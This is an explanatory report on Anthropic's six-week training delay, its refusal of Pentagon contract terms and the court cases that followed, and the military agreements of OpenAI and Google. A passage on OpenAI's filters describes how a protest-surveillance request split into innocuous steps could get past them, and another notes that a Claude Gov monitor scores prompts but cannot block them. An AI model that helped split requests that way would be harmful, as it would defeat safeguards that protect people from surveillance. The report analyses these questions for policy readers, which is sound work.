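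Neither the training delay nor the release pause clearly kept an earlier promise. Anthropic had declared three weeks earlier that it met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, but its framework didn't require a delay when that happened. The company chose a higher standard than its published commitments demanded and gave itself time to reach it. Because its commitments didn't clearly require either step, Anthropic can end both on its own judgment. It has published no test that its security or its classifiers must pass. If training starts in January, outsiders will have trouble telling whether the work was finished or the wait had become too expensive.

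Evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture now work inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's, so they might be able to tell whether its release commitments have held against competition. It is unclear how much they could publish, given how heavily Anthropic redacted METR's November assessment.

The announcement of the training delay begins "We recently decided" without identifying who made the decision. The board may have voted and the trust may have been consulted, but neither has said so. This is a strange omission for a company that built an unusual structure to make this sort of choice. A delay that the trust's directors had insisted on would be much better evidence that the structure works than one the chief executive had wanted all along.

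### What the delays cost Anthropic

Amodei argued that six weeks is a long time in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The pressure was real. Constantin noted that a day before the essay, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models.

Investors don't seem to have minded the delay, which was Anthropic's first major public decision about a model since its shares began trading. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened. If stockholders had expected the delay to lose the company a lot of money, the price should have fallen. But rumours had spread that weekend that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption, so it is hard to say why people bought the shares. The rise at least shows that the decision hadn't yet put the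 company under pressure from its new shareholders.

One commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway, in which case the pause would not have stopped anything. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause after such a public statement. That is a reasonable answer if the concern is that Anthropic lied, but a weaker one if the pause coincided with a gap already in the schedule, because nobody would have needed to lie.

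The staff moves are harder to dismiss. Nolan reported that Anthropic had shifted dozens of technical employees, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. Anthropic could move them back, but it would still have lost months of their work on more capable models, and the employees would know about the reversal.

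### How much time the delays buy

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) uses a model from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, to estimate how long the six-week training delay postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities. The median estimate is only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low.

In the AI Futures Project's model, a six-week delay to pretraining can set Anthropic back by only a few days because research continues in the meantime. When pretraining starts, it uses methods improved during those six weeks, which recovers much of the lost progress. Anthropic mainly loses the new model's help with research during the delay. As a rough illustration (not the AI Futures Project's own calculation), suppose the new model would have made research 6% faster than the current best model does. Going without it for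 42 days would then set research back by about two and a half days (42 × 0.06).

The 14-day wait is shorter but could matter more, because it would apply to every new frontier model. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's latest model to estimate how long such waits would delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). They found a somewhat larger effect than Lifland did, but for a later milestone.

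| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
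| 60–90-day wait | AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60–90-day wait | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5–5 months | Lifland |

Each day of a 14-day wait therefore postpones superintelligence by about 2.6 days (37 divided by 14), whereas each day of the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by about an hour and a half. The gain from waiting is still limited because, as Gould and Bostock explain, researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

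These figures depend on one group's model of how AI speeds up AI research, and they are very uncertain. Lifland's estimates for the 14-day wait also assume that Anthropic keeps it up throughout the period of rapid progress, though the company has promised only an experiment. As progress got faster, a company under pressure from rivals would find each 14-day wait harder to accept, because more progress would happen in two weeks.

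Amodei does not appear to have answered the estimates. They are compatible with his claim that six weeks is substantial, because he was measuring Anthropic's position against its competitors, and a company can lose six weeks of its lead without giving the world much more time. The estimates are harder to reconcile with his larger plan. His September essay argued that an extra year or two before the most critical capabilities arrive could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock conclude that his current proposals would not add that much time.

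The comparison slightly undervalues the training delay, though, because Anthropic said the delay was mainly meant to protect the next model's weights and improve its alignment. Six weeks of security work before a model exists could prevent a theft even if the delay barely changes when dangerous AI arrives. Constantin reported that Anthropic had already found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Without knowing how serious the flaws were, it is hard to say whether that number is impressive or alarming.

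### Whether rivals follow

Amodei calls his strategy a "race to the top", in which a successful company shows that careful practices are possible and others copy them. His evidence comes mostly from hiring. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in a practice after a few candidates mention it.

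Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which pushes other companies to race too. He considers Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate, so he thinks getting rivals to match them doesn't make up for a faster race. Recruitment can also exaggerate the effect, because candidates who want a job at Anthropic have every reason to praise its safety practices.

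Hiring might persuade a rival to publish a report or set up a safety team, but it seems much less likely to persuade one to delay a profitable model. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI echoed the call for guardrails on the day of the essay. However, a company can support a future law without giving up anything now. OpenAI had shelved its own model two months earlier because of the model's test results, not because Anthropic had gone first.

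Amodei still rejects a unilateral halt to AI development. He wrote that a halt would be infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI couldn't be built safely. Lifland would prefer companies to pause research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China.

In January Anthropic will have to decide whether to extend the training delay. If its security work is late and a competitor has just released a better model, that choice will be harder than the one it made in November.

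## Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's contract terms

In February 2026 the US Department of War told Anthropic to drop two restrictions on how the military could use Claude, and threatened to punish the company if it kept them. Anthropic refused. It lost its military contracts and spent the rest of the year in court, where one judge found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against it and an appeals court upheld a separate ban. Anthropic kept these two safety commitments under government pressure, but it had already loosened many of its other restrictions for the military, and it can't check whether the military obeys the two it kept.

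### What Anthropic already allowed

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, who heard Anthropic's case, recounts the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support Top Secret projects. In March 2025 it started using Claude Gov, a version of the model for national security work. That July it signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic, worth up to $200 million, to bring AI into more of its operations.

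Anthropic also wrote a looser usage policy for these customers than for the public. By January 2026 that policy allowed them to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, carry out offensive cyber operations and collect some kinds of intelligence.

The policy had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system like Claude could identify a military target, decide that the conditions for an attack had been met, and launch the weapon by itself.

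### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department wanted Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept an "all lawful uses" clause, which would also cover contractors and subcontractors. Anthropic agreed to drop most of what remained, but not those two restrictions.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, later said that he met Anthropic's leaders on 4 December. According to him, they said the department would need to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the two restrictions. Lin treated this as an offer to be flexible, while Michael saw it as a demand for an "approval role" in military operations. Both descriptions seem fair, since Anthropic was apparently willing to consider exceptions, but an officer who needed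 one during an attack would have had to reach someone at the company first.

The argument became less theoretical after American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the press reported that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir, a military software contractor, about its technology's role in the operation. Michael wrote that the episode made the department doubt whether Anthropic would let its software keep working. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Dario Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to how the department had used Claude.

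It is still unclear what the Anthropic executive asked. Lin found nothing in the government's records to show whether the worry was about Claude's ability to do the job, the legality of the operation or something else. Michael himself wrote that Anthropic's terms "clearly permitted" the use. Since neither side concluded that the restrictions applied, the episode is weak evidence that the restrictions hindered the military. It does show why officers might not want a supplier asking questions about a secret raid.

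On 9 January Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February. According to Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them. The government didn't dispute her account.

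He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies, to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is indispensable.

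Amodei published Anthropic's refusal on 26 February. He accepted that the military makes military decisions, but wrote that the company "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted. He had offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

### The ban

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Department of War and similar users to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal" and declared that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Taken literally, this could have stopped Amazon and Google, which sell cloud services to the military, from supplying Anthropic with computers.

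Within days, the Treasury, the Office of Personnel Management and the agency that regulates housing finance, all civilian agencies, stopped using Claude. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban.

On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws. The reasons came mainly from a four-page memo Michael had written the day before. On 5 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems within 180 days.

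Michael was still negotiating in between. On 4 March he emailed Amodei about Anthropic's latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." It isn't clear what that draft would have changed. Anthropic may have been ready to soften the wording of its restrictions even after refusing to remove them.

### Should a supplier limit lawful military operations?

Anthropic made a technical argument about weapons and a more political one about surveillance. Language models make mistakes, and the danger grows when nobody supervises them. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had concluded from training and testing Claude that it wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. A supplier deserves a hearing on this because it knows a lot about how its product fails, and because the people a mistake might kill have no say in the contract.

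Amodei argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was never written to address. If the government can lawfully hold location records for millions of people, but analysts have to read them one by one, most people keep some privacy because there aren't enough analysts. A model that can read every record takes that privacy away without any change in the law, so a promise to do only what is lawful doesn't protect people much. Anthropic also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user had intended.

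The department's case starts with accountability. Voters elect the president and Congress, which writes the surveillance laws, but they don't elect Anthropic's executives. If those laws are out of date, Congress can tighten them for every agency and supplier, whereas a restriction in one company's contract no longer applies when the government buys from another company.

Joel Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the government, raised a practical objection to the California ruling in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). He argued that it gave too little weight to the uncertainty that follows when a supplier of critical AI reserves control over lawful military uses. Commanders have to know before an operation starts that the software will do its job, and words like "mass" and "autonomous" are vague enough to cause disputes once it is under way.

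The department also couldn't rule out unexpected behavior by inspecting the model. Anthropic trains Claude to respect values such as privacy and political freedom, but nobody can be sure from a model's weights how it will apply those values in a new situation. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Neomi Rao calling the technology "a fundamental black box" at a hearing in May.

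These are good reasons for the department to buy from another company, and Anthropic had offered to make that switch easier. They are much weaker reasons to stop the housing regulator from using Claude, or to forbid a defence contractor from using it for unrelated work.

Anthropic's technical argument for restricting weapons use holds only until its models become accurate enough. The department tests each new model before using it. If those tests one day showed that Claude identified targets more accurately than people do, Anthropic would need a different reason to keep the restriction. The argument about surveillance would get stronger as models improved, but an AI company has less special knowledge of that issue, and elected politicians have a better claim to decide it.

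### Two laws and two courts

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) explains that only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can review one kind of designation, but that it generally can't be the first court to hear other federal claims. Anthropic therefore took its wider complaints about the ban to a district court in California.

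| | Section 3252, from 2010 | Section 4713, from 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm? | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What might they do? | Sabotage a national security system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, "maliciously introduce unwanted function", extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Who heard the challenge? | The district court in California | The D.C. Circuit |
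| What happened? | Lin set the designation aside on 27 August 2026 | Three judges upheld the designation, 2 to 1, on 25 September 2026 |

Lin temporarily blocked the ban on 26 March, less than a month after it began. In August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything, including its challenges to Trump's and Hegseth's announcements and to the section 3252 designation.

Michael's memo had relied mainly on the fear that Anthropic could disable Claude or change how it behaved during a military operation. Anthropic gave the court detailed evidence that it can't access a model once the military has installed it. The government produced nothing to contradict this and dropped the argument. It argued instead that Anthropic might hide something in a future version, but conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings people can't inspect. That left only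 the government's claim that it couldn't trust the company.

Lin concluded that the distrust came from Anthropic's public criticism. The Constitution generally forbids the government to punish a company for its speech, so the government had to show that it would have done the same if Anthropic had stayed quiet. Lin found that it hadn't shown this. For two years the department had praised Claude while accepting the restrictions, and it didn't mention a supply-chain risk in its records until the dispute had reached the newspapers. Michael's memo listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had risen.

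She also found that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before imposing the ban. This mattered because Anthropic could have quickly corrected the department's mistake about remote access. The 2010 law also gave Hegseth no power to stop defence contractors from doing unrelated business with the company.

The government's later conduct made its fear of sabotage harder to believe. In April, White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on Mythos, Anthropic's model with strong hacking abilities, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using it. The six-month phase-out is less damaging to the government's case than it looks, because a military can distrust a supplier and still need time to replace it.

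### How the D.C. Circuit read "manipulate"

The appeals judges had already refused in April to suspend the section 4713 designation while the case continued. The war with Iran had begun the day after Trump's announcement, and the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of courts managing how the military buys AI in wartime, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

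Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Rao, wrote the D.C. Circuit's September ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). He relied on the wording of the 2018 law, which applies if somebody might "manipulate" how a product is designed or works and so "deny" users something it can do. Anthropic shapes Claude's design by training it to refuse certain tasks, and when Claude refuses, it denies the user a function. Government users had already run into such refusals more than once. The judges therefore held that Claude carried the kind of risk the law describes.

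The judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but they held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

Lin had been persuaded by evidence that Anthropic couldn't alter a model already in place. The appeals judges found this insufficient because the department would need newer versions, which Anthropic would also train. The department, they wrote, can't use AI systems that stay "trapped in amber". Lin and the appeals judges were considering different kinds of control. Anthropic can't switch Claude off remotely, but like any developer, it decides how its next model will behave.

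The government's evidence of actual refusals was fairly thin. The example it relied on in California came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude in 2025. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and nothing in the record showed that the agency suspected malice or was unhappy with the result.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She concluded that "manipulate" requires something deliberately subversive and deceptive, because a general word at the end of a list usually takes some of its meaning from the words before it, which here include "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". Anthropic had told the department exactly what it wouldn't allow, and she didn't think Congress had meant the law to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that whichever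 company replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between agreeing to the secretary's demands and risking a designation.

The majority's best argument probably rests on the phrase "any person". The older law covers only an adversary, so Congress evidently wanted the newer one to reach further. But Congress could expand who can create a risk without changing what counts as one. Under the majority's reading, the law seems to cover nearly every software supplier, since nearly all decide what their products won't do. A company whose drones won't fly near airports, for example, has also designed its product to deny a function.

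The law also requires the secretary to find, before excluding a supplier, that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. This requirement may not restrain a secretary very much, because the majority accepted Hegseth's wish for a "clean break" instead of a slow review of each contractor's use of Claude. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in the case, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors now face more uncertainty about what could get them excluded.

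The majority also ruled that even if the department had been wrong to give Anthropic its reasons late, the error was harmless. Anthropic received the reasons on 19 March and answered them, but failed to change Hegseth's mind in June, so the majority saw no sign that an earlier hearing would have helped.

### Did the government punish speech?

The D.C. Circuit agreed with Lin that the Constitution protects Anthropic's public advocacy on AI safety. But the court found that the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its advocacy.

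The dates give that view some support. Hegseth made his threat on 24 February, two days before Amodei published the refusal, and he demanded that Anthropic sign, not that it stay quiet. He carried out the threat when the deadline came.

But Lin had a good reply. The government told her it was worried that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract said. If so, signing the contract wouldn't have removed that risk, so the refusal to sign can't fully explain the designation. Michael's memo also complained at length about the company's public statements.

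Both motives were probably present. The refusal explains why the department acted when it did, but the public dispute better explains why the ban extended to agencies with no military work and why the president called Anthropic's staff "nut jobs". The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the D.C. Circuit reviewed only the narrower exclusion from the department's supply chain. It wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the older law's definition.

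### Appeals and the chance of a settlement

One designation therefore survives. In early September, between the two rulings, Michael posted that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk, the Milwaukee Sun reported in *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*. He was right, because Lin had no authority over the section 4713 designation.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling, either with the same three judges or with the full court. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motives. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it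 has reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small basis for a prediction, but full-court rehearings are rare, so even a few such reversals are notable.

In California, the government had appealed in April against Lin's temporary order, and both sides then agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (Associated Press, 2026) expected the government to fight her final ruling as well. By early December there was no public sign of a decision on the rehearing or of a settlement.

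Michael thought the two sides were very close in March, so a settlement seems possible. It may have become harder since then, because the government now has a ruling in its favour and Anthropic would have trouble explaining to its staff why it accepted a clause it had spent most of a year fighting.

### What the refusal cost

The contract itself was small relative to Anthropic's revenue. It was worth at most $100 million a year, which was about 2% of the company's annualized revenue when it signed the contract in the summer of 2025 and about 0.15% in the third quarter of 2026.

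The designation threatened to cost Anthropic far more. The company told Lin's court that the full set of measures could cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients by 50% to 100%, and its total revenue for 2026 by "multiple billions of dollars". If that means at least $2 billion, Hegseth's threat raised the annual cost of refusing by a factor of 20 or more. Few commercial customers could do anything similar. A bank that dislikes a supplier's terms, for example, can't forbid other companies to deal with that supplier. Anthropic did, however, have an obvious reason to give the court a large estimate.

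The losses Anthropic could document were much smaller. One partner, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, replaced Claude with a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic to ask what the ban meant for them. Defence contractors started reviewing how much they relied on Claude, and many looked for ways to stop using it. The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation in April and said the extent of the financial harm was "not fully clear", according to PBS's *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*.

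By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was running at about 13 times its August 2025 rate. The government's lawyers cited this growth as proof that the ban had done no real damage to the company's reputation.

Lin rightly gave that argument little weight. Her order had blocked most of the measures within a month, so the later growth doesn't show what the full ban would have done. *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic*, an April opinion piece in National Review, noted that the administration was reportedly obeying the order and letting government employees and contractors keep using Claude. Demand for Anthropic's coding tools would also have grown whatever the Pentagon did.

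The commitment should be judged mainly by what Amodei could have expected on 26 February, when he had no court order and the secretary of war had just threatened to cut the company off from every federal agency and anyone affiliated with the military. He might have hoped that the threat was a bluff or that a judge would block it, but he couldn't have counted on either. Anthropic therefore kept its commitment at considerable risk, even though the eventual loss seems to have been modest.

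The commitment was also narrower than the one Anthropic had started with. The company had let national security customers do several things that it forbade to others, and during the negotiations it offered to drop most of the remaining restrictions. Some of those changes may have been sensible, since a policy written for the public will block a lot of ordinary intelligence work, but together they moved Anthropic a long way towards what its customer wanted.

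### Who at Anthropic made the decision

On Anthropic's side of the dispute, Lin names only executives. Amodei exchanged the emails with Michael, attended the meeting with Hegseth alongside Heck, and announced the refusal. It isn't clear whether the directors voted on the refusal or whether the trustees who elect most of them gave any advice. Their absence from Lin's account proves little, because Lin was examining the government's motives, not Anthropic's internal procedures.

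The trust didn't have its full number of directors on the board until April, when the fourth joined. If the directors discussed the refusal, the company's public benefit status would have made it easier to defend, because they could openly weigh the interests of people under surveillance against the lost revenue.

The refusal is therefore good evidence about Amodei, but much weaker evidence about what Anthropic would have done under a chief executive who wanted to sign. The trust's directors might have stopped that chief executive, though nothing known about this dispute shows that they would have.

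### Whether Anthropic can tell if the military obeys

The evidence that helped Anthropic in California proved that the company couldn't interfere with Claude on military systems, but it also proved that the company couldn't see what the military was doing with Claude.

After Anthropic delivers the model to the department or a contractor, it has little further role in running it. It can't read military users' prompts. Claude Gov contains a monitor that scores each prompt for risk, but Anthropic can't see the scores, and the monitor can't block anything. Lin described the two restrictions as "a purely contractual limit", and the department could break them without Anthropic finding out.

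The war with Iran showed how little Anthropic knows about the military's use of Claude. Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that one strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Palantir's Maven system, which helped the military choose targets, reportedly ran on Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Amodei said he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, and that he added that a human makes the final decision.

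Even full knowledge of how the military used the software might not have shown a breach, because a strike that a person approved would normally fall outside the ban on autonomous warfare, however much that person relied on it. Anthropic's restriction depends on what counts as a human decision. An officer who clicks "approve" on a list prepared by a machine has formally made a decision, even without studying the evidence for an hour as another officer might. Nobody outside the military can tell which of these happened without records of how long people spent on each target and how often they rejected a suggestion.

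Anthropic could try to make the model itself refuse. This would not require access to military systems, but the D.C. Circuit's majority treated it as a supply-chain risk. It would also be unreliable, because a model given only one step of a task may not be able to determine whether a person will review its answer.

An inspection agreement would be a better solution. The department could keep logs of how it uses Claude and let an inspector general, or a few Anthropic employees with security clearances, examine a sample afterwards. This would address the department's most reasonable complaint, because nobody would have to telephone the company during an operation. But the department would have to agree to it, and officials who objected to a supplier's questions about the Maduro raid would probably object to this too.

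A restriction has some value even if Anthropic can't check whether the military follows it. Soldiers, officials and contractors know what the military does with Claude, and some of them know what the contract forbids. If one of them reported a banned use, Anthropic could complain, sue or stop supplying new models. Under an "all lawful uses" clause, Anthropic would have no grounds to complain unless the use was illegal.

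## What other developers agreed with the military

OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed to let the military use their models for any lawful purpose, which Anthropic had refused to do. OpenAI negotiated some limits, kept control of its filters, and obtained a clearer ban on domestic surveillance after the public complained. Google reportedly accepted weaker wording and promised to adjust its filters at the government's request. Both companies had published broader restrictions on military work but withdrew them before these talks began.

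The four developers started from similar positions. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced a contract with each of them worth up to $200 million. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), which draws on more than 400 pages that the outlet sued to obtain, reports that the companies also agreed to brief the military on future models, comment on its AI strategy and forecast the risks of their own products. Their terms diverged in 2026, when the Pentagon wanted their models on its classified networks.

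### OpenAI's ban on military use

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited both "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported that the company had deleted the second phrase without announcing it. The new text still told users not to harm people or develop weapons. OpenAI first said it wanted a clearer policy. It later added that it wanted to discuss some national security work, such as building cybersecurity tools with DARPA, a Pentagon research agency.

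There was a decent case for narrowing the ban, which, read literally, might have covered an army clerk's paperwork, but OpenAI could have made that case openly. The January 2024 revision rewrote the commitment and removed the ban, yet the changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) still describes it only as making the rules clearer and more specific to each service.

OpenAI's current policy, in force since 20 November 2026, bans weapons work and prohibits national security uses "without our review and approval". OpenAI can exempt chosen partners from these restrictions, whereas the earlier rule applied to every customer.

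### The agreement of February 2026

OpenAI wrote that it had stayed out of classified work at first because its safeguards weren't ready. It signed a classified agreement on 27 February, the day President Trump banned Anthropic. Sam Altman later called the deal "definitely rushed".

The next day OpenAI published part of the contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The company announced three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions, such as those in a "social credit" system.

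The contract's wording is weaker than those red lines. It permits "all lawful purposes" and bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only where a law, regulation or department policy "requires human control". The department's main policy, Directive 3000.09, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, an analysis by anonymous readers of the blog, points out that the directive doesn't define "appropriate" and that the department can rewrite it.

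OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when it signed, so later changes can't loosen the limits. The published text only partly supports this. It cites the January 2023 version of the directive in a sentence about testing weapons, but the general permission refers to "applicable law" with no date. A national security lawyer the analysts consulted doubted that the permitted uses would stay the same if the law changed.

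OpenAI also argues that its models can't power fully autonomous weapons because they run only in the cloud, and such weapons would need a model on the device. Astral Codex Ten replies that a model in a data centre could steer a drone remotely, as a human pilot does. Jamming or a slow connection would make that harder in some battles, but wouldn't rule it out.

In July OpenAI published principles for national security work that are clearer and more permissive on weapons than its February red line. People must make informed decisions about the type of target, the area and the length of an operation, but needn't approve "every discrete system action". A drone that picks its own targets for two hours inside an approved area could therefore be acceptable, although most people would call it an autonomous weapon. The principles don't rule out work on targeting, but require extra scrutiny of it.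 OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) says the February restrictions are consistent with these principles. That is more plausible for the contract's wording than for the red line OpenAI announced.

### One request, three kinds of limit

Suppose a military office buys a year of phone location records for two million Americans and asks a model to list everyone who attended certain protests and work out where they live. An analyst who spent ten minutes on each person in the records would need about 167 working years, while a model might finish in days.

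Much of this may be legal. In a July letter to Pete Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) wrote that his department regularly acquires vast commercial datasets that include Americans' personal data. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that police generally need a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company, but it didn't decide whether agencies can buy similar data from a broker without one.

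A contract that only refers to existing law adds little protection here. OpenAI's original text barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' "private information", consistent with the legal authorities it listed. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), that wording would have left location, web browsing and financial data from brokers available. The office's lawyers could have approved the protest request by concluding that the purchase was lawful and that openly sold information wasn't private.

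A contract can ban something that the law allows. On 2 March, three days after signing, OpenAI and the department added a ban on "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including with "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". The protest request would now clearly break the contract, and OpenAI could end the agreement over it.

A less blatant request might still succeed. If the office bought the same records to follow one foreign agent, and the model examined 10,000 Americans who passed through the same airports, the department could say that it hadn't tracked them deliberately. Warren asked whether the agreements allow this kind of incidental surveillance. OpenAI also said the department had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, wouldn't use the service without a new agreement, but neither of the two clauses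 OpenAI published mentions those agencies.

Technical safeguards can stop a request before anyone argues about the contract. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its filters, can update them, and will have staff with security clearances involved. A filter could block the protest request but might miss the same job split into smaller requests. An analyst could first ask where each phone spends the night and later match those places to property records, and each step would look like ordinary data work.

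OpenAI's cloud arrangement gives it an advantage over Anthropic, which can't see how the military uses Claude. OpenAI says it can "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. But it accepts in its July principles that its view of highly sensitive work "may appropriately be limited", and it hasn't said how much its staff can see on classified networks. Its control over refusals also carries legal risk, because in September the D.C. Circuit treated a supplier's decision to train a model to refuse tasks as a possible supply-chain risk, and that reasoning could apply to OpenAI.

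### Who sets the refusal rate

The military asked OpenAI for a model that refuses less. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document that calls for "OpenAI Mission Models" with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that the document was the department's draft, that it rejected the phrase, and that the final contract doesn't contain it.

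A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours after The Intercept contacted OpenAI. The department later said the phrase wasn't in any active contract with OpenAI. None of the released documents was labeled a draft, but officials do sometimes release the wrong file, and OpenAI's denial is specific enough that the real contract could disprove it. Neither side has produced that contract. In the version signed on 27 February, the government blacked out the section about these models and one headed "System Oversight".

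If OpenAI's account is right, the company kept its commitment to a technical safeguard that the department wanted weakened, though the department hasn't said how hard it pushed for the change.

### Google's weapons pledge

In 2018, Google employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage as part of choosing targets. Several resigned, and Google decided not to renew the contract. The protests also led Google to publish AI principles that June, in which it promised not to build weapons, other technology designed mainly to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people", or surveillance tools that violated international norms.

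The pledge seems to have influenced at least one decision. In October 2018 Google dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles. It also lacked some of the security certifications for the job, so it might not have won the contract anyway.

Google removed the pledge in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. Hassabis had reportedly helped secure a ban on military uses of DeepMind's technology when Google bought the laboratory in 2014.

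Five months after removing the pledge, Google signed its $200 million contract. The old wording might not have blocked that contract, because a general-purpose model like Gemini isn't designed mainly to injure people. But employees could have quoted it when the military wanted help choosing targets. Google rewrote its commitment, and the timing makes the change look more like a retreat than a routine update.

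After an internal ethics review, Google withdrew in February 2026 from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Tom's Hardware. By then, no published promise required Google to withdraw. The decision suggests that some people inside the company could still stop a project, at least when it was plainly about weapons.

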